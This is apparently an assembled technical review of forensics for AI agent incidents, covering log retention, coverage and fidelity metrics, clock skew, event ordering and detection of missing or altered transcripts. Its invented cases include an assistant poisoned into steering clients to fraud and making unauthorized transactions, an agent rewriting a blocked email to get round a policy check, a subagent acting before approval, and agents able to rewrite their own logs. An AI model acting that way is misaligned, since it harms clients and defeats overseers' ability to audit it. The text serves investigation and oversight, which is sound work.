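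The running example is an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The firm compares logs, prompts and retrieved documents, and finds that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that its policy checks ran as configured. This supports a conclusion of medium confidence. The model's provider traces the steering to poisoned training examples and can be much more confident in its conclusion. A regulator who investigates later has only reported outputs, and by then the provider has updated the model.

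In agent reviews generally, a model's name may not identify the exact version that ran. An OpenClaw transcript records the name and any switch to another model during the session, but the provider may since have changed the model behind that name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it, which outside investigators don't yet have.

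They also adapt the old digital forensics rule of collecting first what will disappear first. Their order starts with the memory of the chips that run the model, then the assembled context, network traffic and tool requests in transit, the host computer's memory, and the serving logs. Document stores come next, followed by saved tool-call records and agent memory, the model's weights, and finally the training data. The last items often reveal the most about causes such as poisoning, but the party that first notices the harm is usually the least able to obtain them.

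The ranking is a sensible default, but it doesn't match OpenClaw's retention settings. The context ranks second among the records to preserve, yet OpenClaw may now keep it for 14 days, while the runtime logs, ranked fifth, last one day. An investigator is better off checking the retention settings of the product at hand. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a set of real investigations.

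### Coverage and fidelity

A surviving record can be of little use if it lacks the detail needed to reconstruct what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but includes neither the query nor the data that came back. The paper proposes separate measures for whether a log covers an action and whether someone can reconstruct the action from it.

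Let *R* be the set of actions that matter for the review, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations to subagents, and let *C* be those of them for which the record has at least one field. Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions that appear at all:

ACR = |*C*| / |*R*|

For an action *s*, let *N*(*s*) be the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct its outward effect and *K*(*s*) the fields that the record keeps. Record Fidelity is the average share of needed fields, taken over the covered actions:

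RF = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ |*N*(*s*) ∩ *K*(*s*)| / |*N*(*s*)|, summed over every *s* in *C*

Suppose an agent takes five relevant actions, and that each needs four fields: the tool, its arguments, the result and the time.

| Action | Fields in the record | Share of needed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Tool, arguments, result, time | 1.00 |
| Sending an email | Tool, arguments, time | 0.75 |
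| Querying a database | Tool, time | 0.50 |
| Requesting a web page | Tool | 0.25 |
| Deleting a file | None | Not covered |

Four of the five actions appear, so ACR is 4/5 = 0.8. RF is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.625. Multiplying the two gives 0.5, the share of needed fields that survive across all five actions.

RF should not be reported alone, because the unrecorded deletion doesn't lower it. If the software stopped recording web requests, RF would rise to 0.75 even though the record got worse, and only the drop in ACR to 0.6 would reveal the problem. Both measures also treat every field and action as equally important, so a missing time counts as much as the missing target of a deletion. Calculating ACR requires knowing everything the agent did, which a reviewer can't learn from the log alone. The measure therefore suits controlled tests, or cases with an independent record, such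 as the file-system logs in the study of planted modules.

When a reviewer has a specific rule to check, a single field can matter more than either average. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a machine can test, such as a requirement that the user approve a certain tool before the agent uses it. The result of such a check is compliance, violation, or undecidable. If no record has an approval field, the result is always undecidable, however many tool calls the log contains. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, a reviewer can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the rule.

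An agent can record enough fields without slowing down much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a layer between the model and its tools that records each call's tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, so independent measurements would help, but even a delay ten times longer would hardly matter to the user. Storage and privacy are likely to be the bigger problems, since full arguments and outputs include customers' data.

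### Agent functions and program calls

The coverage and fidelity of a record depend on what counts as an action, and a record that is complete at one level can omit nearly everything at the level below. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case from GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports from web pages and the user's own documents. A user complained that a report contained false information. The program's trajectory log, a record of the agent's steps, held the task, the research plan, the addresses of the web pages and the requests to the model provider. An analyst used the log to rule out manipulated web pages and fabrication by the model. That left the knowledge base, where somebody must have planted a false document.

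The log recorded only the agent's functions, such as searching or planning, and not the underlying program calls, so the analyst could not trace the false content further. The analyst wanted to find the file and line of the call whose return value first brought that content into the program. If the program had logged that call's arguments, they would identify the poisoned document among what may be hundreds. Otherwise, the developers would at least learn where to add a log statement.

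An automatic analysis of the source code found 1,895 calls that might have let in untrusted content. The analyst then located the code that had printed the log lines and discarded every call that could not lead there, but this removed only a fifth of the calls and left 1,518. The call responsible was loader.load(). To see that it read from the knowledge base, the analyst had to trace the variable "loader" to its definition, inspect several classes that read different file types, and use the name of the surrounding function as a clue. Cai and colleagues estimate that doing this for every candidate would take hours.

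The tool Origin sorts the functions in an agent's source code into a few regions by the kind of information they handle. One region takes in requests, one plans and acts, one recalls stored material, and one assembles prompts. Developers label between 2.4% and 8.9% of the functions by hand, and rules infer labels for the rest, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.88. The analyst can then search for places where recalled material can flow into a prompt and from there into an action, and follow up with a query about the flow between two particular variables.

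Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attacks against five applications: GPT-Researcher, the chat assistant Quivr, and the programming tools aider, MetaGPT and SWE-agent. In all eight, an analyst narrowed the candidates to the single correct entry point, using two queries in five incidents and four in the other three. The first query in each stage cut the part of the program to inspect to between 6% and 36% of the original. Three existing code analysers, even when given the right answer as input, failed to confirm it in 23 of 24 attempts, mostly because they could not trace the data all the way through.

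The result is impressive, but the researchers appear to have staged the attacks themselves, so nobody yet knows how the tool performs on a breach whose explanation isn't known in advance. The method is also limited because source code establishes only how data could have travelled. The claim that it took that route on the day in question is still an inference from the trajectory log.

Cai and colleagues designed Origin for applications whose code fixes the order of steps. They exclude agents such as OpenClaw, where the model chooses at run time what to do next, though these are the agents that most need reviewing. A reviewer can't tell from such an agent's source code alone which tool brought in the malicious data. SWE-agent also has a loop in which the model chooses the next step, but Origin succeeded there only because the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside the loop.

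The transcript of an agent like OpenClaw names each tool call and its arguments, so an investigator starts with more information than the analyst of GPT-Researcher had. But a single shell command may start a program that opens hundreds of files and contacts several servers, and the transcript will contain only the command and whatever the program printed. To see the rest, a reviewer needs operating system or network records, which exist only if someone turned them on beforehand.

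## Putting events from different clocks in order

A reviewer can fill gaps in a transcript with the operating system's records and the log of a network proxy, a server through which an organisation routes its web traffic. These records usually come from several machines, each with its own clock, and programs differ in when they timestamp an action. A tool such as psort sorts the merged records by timestamp despite these differences, so the reviewer has to judge how much of that order to trust.

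### What a timestamp can mean

Heinzl and Nissl (2026) distinguish several meanings of time in *Timestamps Are Not a Time Model*, a survey of software that detects intrusions from a computer's own records. Event time is when a sensor recorded an action, according to the sensor's clock. For example, Linux's audit system records an event time when a file is opened. Observation time is when the record reached the system that collects it. File metadata time is one of the times a file system keeps for each file and updates by its own rules. The November date of the nmap program on Dana's server was a file metadata time.

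Suppose a laptop that is offline from 09:00 to 11:30 records a deletion at 09:10 and delivers the record to the company's SIEM at 11:31. The event time in the record is still right. But an analyst who sorts by arrival time will put the deletion after everything the office servers did while the laptop was offline, and might look for its cause among things that happened two hours later.

Causal order is a relation between two events rather than a time on a clock, so it holds even if both clocks are wrong. For example, a program has to start before it can open a file, and a machine has to send a message before another can receive it. But causal order covers only events that some record connects, and a lost record can break the connection. Many pairs of events have no causal order, and happening close together in time doesn't give them one.

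### Skew, drift, time zones and precision

Breitinger and colleagues use "skew" for the difference between the readings of two clocks and "drift" for a clock's gradual departure from the correct time, which changes in temperature or voltage can cause. Network engineers often use the words differently. Huston (2026), in *Revisting Time*, calls the difference between two clocks "offset" and the rate at which that difference changes "skew". A log analyst may therefore give a server's skew in seconds, while a network engineer may give it in seconds per day. The forensic definitions apply below.

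Small clock errors accumulate. SANS ISC's *Incident-response without NTP* considers a clock with an error of 0.001%, or nearly one second a day. After two months without correction, the clock will be almost a minute off.

Examiners commonly compare a machine's clock with a trusted one when they seize the machine, then shift the whole timeline by the difference. Plaso has an option for this. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) points out that one shift can't repair a clock that was wrong for a while and then corrected. If the clock was right on the day of the seizure, the shift is zero, and events recorded while it was wrong keep their incorrect times.

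Time zones produce errors of whole hours. Windows stores the times in its event logs and registry in UTC, the world's reference time, but uses local time in its log of device installations. Dreier and colleagues use this difference to find a machine's past time zones. When somebody plugs in a USB stick for the first time, all three sources get an entry at nearly the same moment, so the difference between the local and UTC times shows the time zone on that occasion. The registry's time zone setting shows only the most recent one. OSDFIR recommends writing the offset as a number, such as +02:00, because abbreviations and daylight-saving rules change, and warns that some older system logs omit the year.

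Limited precision causes subtler mistakes. FAT, an old file system that many memory cards still use, stores a file's creation time to 10 milliseconds, its last write to two seconds, and its last access only to the day. In Metz's example, somebody opens a file at 14:37:33 on 18 April 2021 in central Europe, two hours ahead of UTC. FAT records only the date. The timeline tool fills in midnight, which becomes 22:00 on 17 April in UTC, so even an analyst who searches all of 18 April in UTC will miss the entry. A version of FAT that rounded to the nearest day would have stored 19 April.

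The invented midnight can also make an innocent file look suspicious. Metz shows a timeline that lists a file as created at 01:20:38 on 21 August 2003 and accessed at 00:00:00 the same day. A reader might conclude that somebody opened the file before it existed and must have tampered with it. In June 2021, Plaso added a "dynamic time" option to show times closer to their stored precision, but in Metz's sample it removes only the fractions of a second and still shows the access at midnight.

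It would be safer to treat such an access time as an interval that covers the whole day. In 2012, Hargreaves and Patterson proposed giving each timestamp an earliest and a latest possible value. According to Dreier and colleagues, mainstream tools still don't do this because intervals are hard to display and handle.

### When a gap between two timestamps proves order

Intervals also give a rule for comparing clocks. Every record has a clock bound, the largest error assumed for the clock that stamped it, including any rounding. Let *a* and *b* be two events with timestamps *t*ₐ and *t*ᵦ, and let δₐ and δᵦ be the bounds of their clocks. From these bounds alone, Heinzl and Nissl allow the conclusion that *a* came first only if

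*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ > δₐ + δᵦ

When two events are stamped by different clocks, the order is certain only if the timestamps differ by more than the sum of the clocks' error bounds, because the first event may have happened as late as its bound allows and the second as early as its bound allows. Suppose a server with a bound of 0.5 seconds stamps a login at 10:00:00.0, and a database with a bound of 2 seconds stamps a deletion at 10:00:01.8. The gap of 1.8 seconds is smaller than the sum of the bounds, 2.5 seconds. The login may have happened as late as 10:00:00.5 and the deletion as early as 09:59:59.8, so the deletion may well have come first. If the database had stamped the deletion at 10:00:02.6, the deletion could have happened no earlier than 10:00:00.6, and the login would certainly have come first.

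If the gap is too small, the order of the events is unknown, and they were not necessarily simultaneous. The rule is stricter than necessary for two records from the same clock, because a constant error shifts both equally. A machine whose clock is four hours slow still records its own events in the right order, as long as nobody resets the clock between them and the timestamps are fine enough to tell the events apart.

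Few detection tools let a reader apply the rule. Heinzl and Nissl work through an attack in which somebody reads a password on one machine and then uses it to log in to another. The claim that the theft came before the login depends on the offset between the two machines' clocks. But none of the current detectors in their survey that trace links between processes and files states a limit on how far apart the clocks may be. An analyst who receives an alert from one of them cannot tell whether its steps happened in the order shown or only appear that way because the clocks disagree.

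### Where a clock bound comes from

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol, or NTP. A client sends a request at time *T*₁ by its own clock. The server receives it at *T*₂ and replies at *T*₃ by the server's clock, and the client gets the reply at *T*₄. The client then estimates how far it lags behind the server:

offset = ½ [(*T*₂ − *T*₁) + (*T*₃ − *T*₄)]

It also calculates how long the messages spent travelling:

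round trip = (*T*₄ − *T*₁) − (*T*₃ − *T*₂)

The estimate of the offset assumes that the request and the reply take equally long to travel. Suppose a client's clock is 100 milliseconds slow, its request takes 30 milliseconds to arrive, the server needs 10 to answer, and the reply takes 50. Counting in milliseconds from the client's reading when it sends the request, *T*₁ is 0, *T*₂ is 130, *T*₃ is 140 and *T*₄ is 90. The estimated offset is ½ (130 + 50) = 90, which is 10 too low, half the difference between the two travel times. The error can't exceed half the total travel time, which is 40 milliseconds here, so the client can calculate a limit on its error as well as the time.

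According to Huston, NTP maintains such maximum error bounds and is accurate to a few milliseconds over long distances. If an organisation saved these bounds with its logs, a later investigator would not have to guess them. NTP normally corrects a clock gradually, typically by half a millisecond per second, so an error of 100 milliseconds takes 200 seconds to disappear, and the skew changes throughout that time.

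Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) sampled more than 8,000 web servers for over six months and found that only about 74% had clocks within 10 seconds of UTC. An investigator who assumed every clock was accurate to within 10 seconds would have been wrong about roughly one server in four. The 74% figure is now mostly of historical interest.

A later measurement, reported in Huston's *Is the Internet Running Late?*, covered users' devices. A script in online advertisements collected about 202 million clock readings in the third quarter of 2018. About 53% were within 2 seconds of the reference clock, 92% within a minute and 98.27% within an hour. The method was uncertain by about a second. The errors clustered at whole hours, and 0.5% of the devices were exactly one hour behind, which suggests that many of the larger errors came from clocks that kept time well enough but were set wrong.

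The newest study, *BigTime* (Huppert, Moura and colleagues, 2026), examined the services that devices use to set their clocks. It compared the time services of seven companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose customers have billions of devices, with four test machines that got their time from GPS satellites. The services were mostly accurate, but three Microsoft servers were wrong by up to 50 milliseconds for several hours. The study doesn't measure how closely the customers' devices follow the servers.

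Given these results, a bound of 2 seconds seems cautious for a well-run server that synchronises regularly, but far too small for a laptop set to the wrong hour. To choose a bound, a reviewer needs evidence about the particular clock as well as averages.

### Testing a clock with time anchors

In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) look for this evidence in what they call time anchors, which are artifacts with two times for the same occurrence, one from the machine's own clock (*T*ₛ) and one from a reliable outside source (*T*ₑ). The clock's skew at that moment was *T*ₑ − *T*ₛ, which is zero if the clock was right. A cached web page can serve as an anchor because the web server puts its own time in the response and the browser adds the local time of access.

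They tested the idea by carrying out the same web searches and other tasks on two copies of a Windows 10 machine, one with its clock left alone and the other with its clock set back from 16:04 to 13:09. On the altered copy, the browser history recorded one Google search at about 13:10, but the times embedded in the search addresses and cached pages were about 16:05. An examiner could therefore work out that the clock was about 2 hours and 55 minutes slow when the user made the search. On the unaltered copy, the embedded and local times agreed.

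Anchors can mislead too. Even on the untouched machine, many cached pages had local and server times that differed by hours or days. Some web servers may have had bad clocks, and others may have reported the page's upload time. When a user refreshed a page, the browser reused an address that contained the time of the first visit. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence, but several independent anchors with the same skew are much stronger.

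Many events leave no anchor. Creating a file on a disk, for example, usually involves no outside clock. Vanini and colleagues explain why anchors a few minutes either side can't be relied on to confirm the time of such an event. For example, a file might have a last access time of 10:02, with sound anchors shortly before and after it in the list. Somebody may have opened the file at 15:02 while the clock was five hours slow. The entry would still appear between two anchors from the morning, because the examiner sorted the list by the very clock in question.

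In such cases an examiner should also look for signs that the clock was changed. In another experiment, the researchers set a clock back by nearly four hours, created some files, and later let Windows correct the time. The Windows time service recorded the correction from 11:29:03 to 15:22:59 UTC, and the security log recorded the manual change. In the browser history, the record numbers kept rising while the times went backwards. These signs would warn the examiner that a file stamped 13:10 might date from the real 13:10 or from the period when the clock was slow, but they would not show which.

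Vanini and colleagues do not consider timestamps that someone altered after the machine wrote them. They also had to find the anchors by hand, because Plaso does not extract many of the outside times, such as those in email headers. Outside times can also come from other machines, and earlier researchers had compared browser records with an internet provider's proxy logs. An AI agent that uses a model over the internet contacts the model provider's server before every step. If the agent software saved the server's time with each response, a run would contain an anchor every few seconds, far more often than on an ordinary computer.

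### Order without clocks

Some records have an order that doesn't depend on a clock. A program usually adds new lines at the end of a log, and many databases number their rows as they insert them. Dreier and colleagues call each set of comparable values a time domain. Line numbers in one log form a domain, and the timestamps on the same lines form another.

Two kinds of link can connect domains. In a *coincidence*, two values refer to the same moment, such as a line's number and its timestamp. In a *precedence*, one value must have existed before the other, as when a web server stamps a response before the browser records the visit. Following these links yields a partial order, which leaves some pairs of events unordered, whereas Psort's flat list has to order every pair. If two files have the same creation date on a file system that stores only the day, the one with the lower file number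 came first, provided the system numbers files in order of creation and doesn't reuse numbers. A research prototype draws such conclusions automatically, but an analyst still has to specify the domains and the links between them.

Agent transcripts suit this approach well because agent software can give each record its own identifier and that of its parent, the record it follows. A reviewer can follow the parents back from the last record to the first and recover the order of the session, even if the clock jumped backward during it. A tool's result comes after the call with the same identifier. Everything a subagent did comes after the call that started it and, if the main agent waited, before the main agent received the answer.

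The chain doesn't connect two subagents that work in parallel. Each has its own sequence, and no parent identifier links a step in one to a step in the other. The chain also doesn't include events on a web server or a proxy, which has no information about the agent's records. To order these events, the reviewer needs clocks again, or some trace that one party left in the other's records.

### One agent run in three logs

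In an invented run, Dana asks an agent to compare a supplier's price list with her shop's, and to send the supplier a correction once she has approved it. The agent starts two subagents in parallel, a reader and a sender. The reader downloads the price list and writes its findings to a notes file. The sender reads the notes and sends the correction.

One machine runs the agent software and stamps all the transcripts, with a clock bound of 0.5 seconds. The commands run on a second machine, whose audit log records the use of files. All web traffic passes through a proxy with a bound of 2 seconds. Sorted by their timestamps, the relevant entries look like this:

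| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:40.0 | Transcript, reader | Start of call r1, download of the price list |
| 14:01:40.6 | Transcript, reader | End of call r1 |
| 14:01:41.5 | Proxy | Download of the price list |
| 14:02:04.1 | Transcript, reader | Start of call r2, writing the notes |
| 14:02:04.5 | Transcript, sender | Start of call s1, reading the notes |
| 14:02:04.9 | Transcript, sender | End of call s1 |
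| 14:02:05.2 | Transcript, reader | End of call r2 |
| 14:02:07.3 | Host audit log | Reading of the notes file |
| 14:02:07.8 | Host audit log | Last write to the notes file |
| 14:02:11.8 | Transcript, sender | Start of call s2, a script that sends the correction |
| 14:02:13.0 | Transcript, main agent | Dana's approval |
| 14:02:14.6 | Transcript, sender | End of call s2 |
| 14:02:14.8 | Proxy | Upload of the correction |

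The reviewer wants to know whether the sender read finished notes, and whether the correction left before Dana approved it.

It helps to put the starts and ends back together before answering. Metz notes that Plaso shows a program's start and its termination as separate entries, so a reader can see what happened around each moment but not easily how long the program ran. The same happens here. The start and end of r2 are three rows apart, and in a real timeline thousands of unrelated rows could separate them. As in the OpenClaw logs that Gruber and Hilgert examined, the call identifiers make it possible to pair them:

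| Call | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 14:01:40.0 | 14:01:40.6 | 0.6 s |
| r2 | 14:02:04.1 | 14:02:05.2 | 1.1 s |
| s1 | 14:02:04.5 | 14:02:04.9 | 0.4 s |
| s2 | 14:02:11.8 | 14:02:14.6 | 2.8 s |

Subtracting a call's start time from its end time gives a reliable duration even if the transcript clock is off by a constant amount, because the error cancels. Pairing starts with ends also shows which calls overlapped and which have no recorded end, either because the call crashed or hung or because the record was lost.

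Calls r2 and s1 overlap, so the transcripts don't show whether the notes were complete when the sender read them. The call that started first may not have finished its work first. The audit log does show the order, because a single clock timestamped both file operations. The sender read the file at 07.3 and the reader was still writing to it at 07.8, so the sender worked from unfinished notes.

In the merged list, both file operations appear more than two seconds after the calls that caused them had ended, because the two machines' clocks disagree. The read must have happened during s1, which puts the audit log's clock between 2.4 and 2.8 seconds ahead of the transcript's. The last write must have happened during r2, which puts it between 2.6 and 3.7 seconds ahead. If the skew was constant, it was between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds, and the reviewer can correct the order by moving the audit entries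 earlier by an amount in that range.

The proxy stamped the upload 1.8 seconds after the transcript's time for Dana's approval. With clock error bounds of 0.5 and 2 seconds, the gap would have to exceed 2.5 seconds to show that the approval came first, so the order is unknown. Call s2 doesn't settle the order either, because it began before the approval and ended after it.

The earlier download can be used to estimate the difference between the two clocks. It passed through the proxy during r1, between 40.0 and 40.6 on the transcript's clock, and the proxy stamped it 41.5, so the proxy's clock was between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds ahead. This works much like a time anchor, except that neither clock needs to be right, because only their difference matters for the order. If the difference stayed the same for the next half minute, the upload took place between 14:02:13.3 and 14:02:13.9 on the transcript's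 clock, shortly after the approval.

That conclusion depends on which moment the proxy's timestamp marks. Some proxies stamp a request when it arrives and others when it is complete. If this one stamps completion and the upload took one second, the upload began between 12.3 and 12.9, before Dana had approved anything. More precise clocks wouldn't settle this, so the reviewer has to check the proxy's documentation or settings. Whichever moment the proxy stamps, the sender did not wait for permission, because it started its script 1.2 seconds before the approval, by the same clock.

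## Missing and altered records

A reviewer can order Dana's entries only because they exist and nobody has changed them. Without the proxy's line for the upload, the reviewer couldn't have narrowed down when the correction left. In the OSDFIR post, Metz uses the term *information underflow* for having too little information to prove or disprove a hypothesis. For example, an analyst wants to know whether somebody tampered with a file, but the timeline includes only the Windows file table and not the USN journal, the file system's running list of changes. The remaining entries still form an orderly list, so an analyst who doesn't notice the gap may attribute the outcome to the nearest entry. In another of Metz's examples, that entry is a command that ran just before the incident but turns out to run on a regular schedule.

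### Records lost without intent

Records usually go missing for ordinary reasons. Programs rotate their logs and delete the oldest, crashes destroy entries that a program hasn't saved yet, and agent software discards some of its records within a day by default.

Audit logs can also lose records when the system is overloaded. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) tested loggers by having one process flood a machine with system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Linux Audit, the standard logger, dropped nearly all of these events once the process reached 1% of its top speed. Another logger, LTTng, lost about 60% on a 32-core machine. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) found losses of 31% to 98% under heavy load in existing loggers, including some built to reveal tampering. The paper's own design lost almost nothing,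 so such losses are avoidable. An agent that starts a large build or test suite can also create many processes at once, and the audit log may then have gaps just when the agent was busiest.

Agent software can also omit things by design. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in SWE-agent, which accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, records from 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. Every record looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the agent software.

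A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that the event didn't happen. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish "a logon was recorded" from "a logon occurred". If the records *K* contain no trace of a logon *q*, an investigator cannot derive the logon (*K* ⊭ *q*). To conclude that no logon took place (*K* ⊨ ¬*q*), the investigator must also assume that the source is complete for that kind of event and that period. For example, if a proxy log has no uploads between two and three o'clock, an investigator can conclude that the agent uploaded nothing in that hour only if all traffic had to pass through the proxy and the proxy lost no lines. Software can help find suspicious gaps. Metz mentions automatic checks for gaps in logs and a feature of Timesketch, a timeline analysis program, that is meant to guide analysts to the data their question requires.

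### Who could have changed the evidence

If ordinary loss doesn't explain a gap or a contradiction, the investigator has to ask what the people involved could have done to the records. Heinzl and Nissl separate four kinds of power over evidence. Someone may be able to:

- change only the metadata of files, such as their timestamps;
- delete or delay individual records;
- control one machine or one logging program;
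- control every sensor.

These powers overlap, and the list doesn't rank them by strength. But if one party controls every sensor, records alone can't establish that an unrecorded event took place. Heinzl and Nissl also distinguish power over evidence from power over behaviour. An intruder who imitates an administrator's routine work leaves an accurate record of misleading actions, and comparing logs won't expose the imitation.

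Research on intrusion detection has mostly set aside the problem of missing and altered records. Heinzl and Nissl audited 38 papers on detectors that follow links between processes and files. In 28 of them, the researchers either trusted the operating system's kernel, its audit system or the stored logs, or declared manipulation of the evidence out of scope. None of the 38 papers states which conclusions would hold if somebody deleted, delayed or forged records. Assuming that records are intact is reasonable when studying detection on its own, but an investigator who relies on such a detector makes the same assumption. The count comes from a single reading of each paper, with AI assistance and no independent second coder, so it may be off by a few.

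### Corroboration by other sources

Forensic examiners respond by comparing a doubtful record with one that the suspect could not write to, or at least could not easily change.

Sometimes the second record is on the same disk. NTFS, the usual Windows file system, keeps two sets of timestamps for each file. According to *Timestamp Patterns in Windows Forensics* in ERCIM News, one set is easily accessible, while normally only the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, changes the other. A mismatch is a reason to look closer, but it isn't proof of tampering. *Time for Truth*, a study of NTFS, points out that ordinary file operations also produce a wide variety of timestamp patterns. Heinzl and Nissl recommend first ruling out clock errors, confusion between two files, and harmless programs that preserve old dates. The package manager that gave nmap a November date on Dana's server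 was one such program.

Other records can survive when somebody clears the Windows event logs. Raesa, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics*, build detection rules on Prefetch files and the USN journal, which Windows maintains separately from the event logs. Clearing the logs requires administrator rights, so the method assumes an intruder who had those rights but left Prefetch and the journal alone. The researchers list tampering with these artifacts as a limitation. It is a serious one, because an intruder with administrator rights may have altered or deleted them too.

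Copies on other machines are safer. Many organisations forward event logs to a SIEM, and clearing the original log doesn't remove copies already sent. But Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues describe a short delay between a system call and its log entry, during which an intruder who gains full control may still interfere with the entry. Forwarding also can't capture events that a machine doesn't log, so a SIEM may hold a good record up to the moment somebody switched logging off and nothing after it.

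Old copies of the same source can also help reveal missing or altered records. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) describes a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart in which the examiners had only databases to work with. They recovered earlier backups and compared the versions table by table, looking for added, deleted or altered rows. They also searched for records out of sequence and compared database times with file system times to detect backdating.

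### Scoring how well a source resists tampering

When sources conflict, an examiner has to decide which to trust more. Vanini and colleagues propose seven factors to consider: whether the user can see the source, whether they have permission to change it, whether the machine has software that could edit it, whether there are traces of that software being used, whether the source is encrypted, what format it has, and how regularly its data is organised. Each factor gets a score from 1 (little concern) to 3 (high concern).

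In the main case study, someone connects a USB stick to a Windows computer, which leaves entries in a log of device installations, the registry and the event logs. The table gives two scores for each factor, the first for a computer whose user can approve administrator prompts and the second for a company computer whose user has no such rights.

| Factor | Installation log | Registry key for USB storage | Event logs |
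|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Permissions | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Editing software | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Traces of access | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Encryption | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| File format | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Organisation of the data | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

On the user's own computer, the event logs are the most trustworthy source, mainly because Windows includes no program for editing them. The installation log is plain text, so it could have been edited in Notepad, which somebody had run on the machine, although no trace connected Notepad with this file. If the times conflicted and the examiner had no other evidence, the event logs would be more believable. On the company computer, the three sources are almost equally trustworthy. The same file can therefore be weak evidence against one person and fairly strong evidence against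 another, depending on what each could do on the machine.

The scores can't be added, because a 3 for visibility and a 3 for permissions don't represent the same amount of risk, and nobody has measured how much each factor matters. Vanini and colleagues intend the simple scale for ordinary cases and would want finer scoring for those involving highly skilled attackers. They also leave out sources on other machines, such as network server logs, which often provide the best corroboration.

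### What an agent can write to

The same questions apply to agent transcripts, such as those that Gruber and Hilgert found in the home directory of OpenClaw's user. The file isn't encrypted, and if the agent's shell commands run under that user's account and outside a container, the agent has both the permission and the software to change its own transcript. The transcript would then get the worst possible score on three of the seven factors. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple JSON log that a malicious tool or skill (an add-on that teaches the agent a task) can overwrite. The paper recommends restricting who may write to the log and using storage that accepts only additions, as operating systems have long done for their own logs. These measures protect the log only if the agent can't undo them.

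A transcript that the agent could have changed is weaker evidence than a log outside its reach, such as one kept by a proxy on another machine. Where both exist, the reviewer should compare them. None of this means that agents commonly falsify their transcripts.

If OpenClaw's runtime logs contain a tool call that the transcript lacks, someone may have tampered with the transcript, the software may have failed to save the call, as SWE-agent did, or the call may belong to a subagent or scheduled job with its own transcript. The reviewer can search those other transcripts for the call's identifier and check whether neighbouring calls appear in both records. A transcript line whose parent is missing also shows that part of the record has been lost. A call that is in the transcript but not in the runtime logs is less suspicious, since those logs last only a day.

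Agreement between the two records is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because the same program writes both. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the agent software wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the software itself wrote.

Careful reading doesn't make up for the lack of a second record. Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or added a single item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether somebody had altered them. The readers saw the unaltered versions separately.

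| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations partly because it flagged so many unaltered records. In a test specifically for omitted replies, neither of the two models used could tell those records from unaltered ones. Stronger models may detect more rewrites and additions, but no reader can detect a removal from the record alone if it leaves no break in the numbering or the story.

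### Sealed logs and logs held elsewhere

A common protection is the hash chain. For each entry *eᵢ* the software computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *eᵢ*)

If somebody changes an entry in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash, so a reviewer can find the break by recomputing the chain. This check does not catch every change. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents in biology, points out that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log that has lost its last hundred entries still verifies. Anyone who controls both the log and its verification can also alter an entry and recompute the chain so that it verifies. The reviewer therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from another party.

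Even a properly anchored hash chain covers only what the software writes to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), an audit log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. To test the effect of such gaps, Dai and colleagues made one agent program omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the program's own hash-chain verification.

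Their alternative is a ledger that a separate process keeps at the two points the agent software can't avoid. It logs every model request and reply at one, and every process started and file changed at the other. A script then compares the ledger with the agent's record to find events missing from the record and entries the ledger doesn't support. In the strictest test, where the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for unsupported entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test on five record formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers extended the list of harmless differences.

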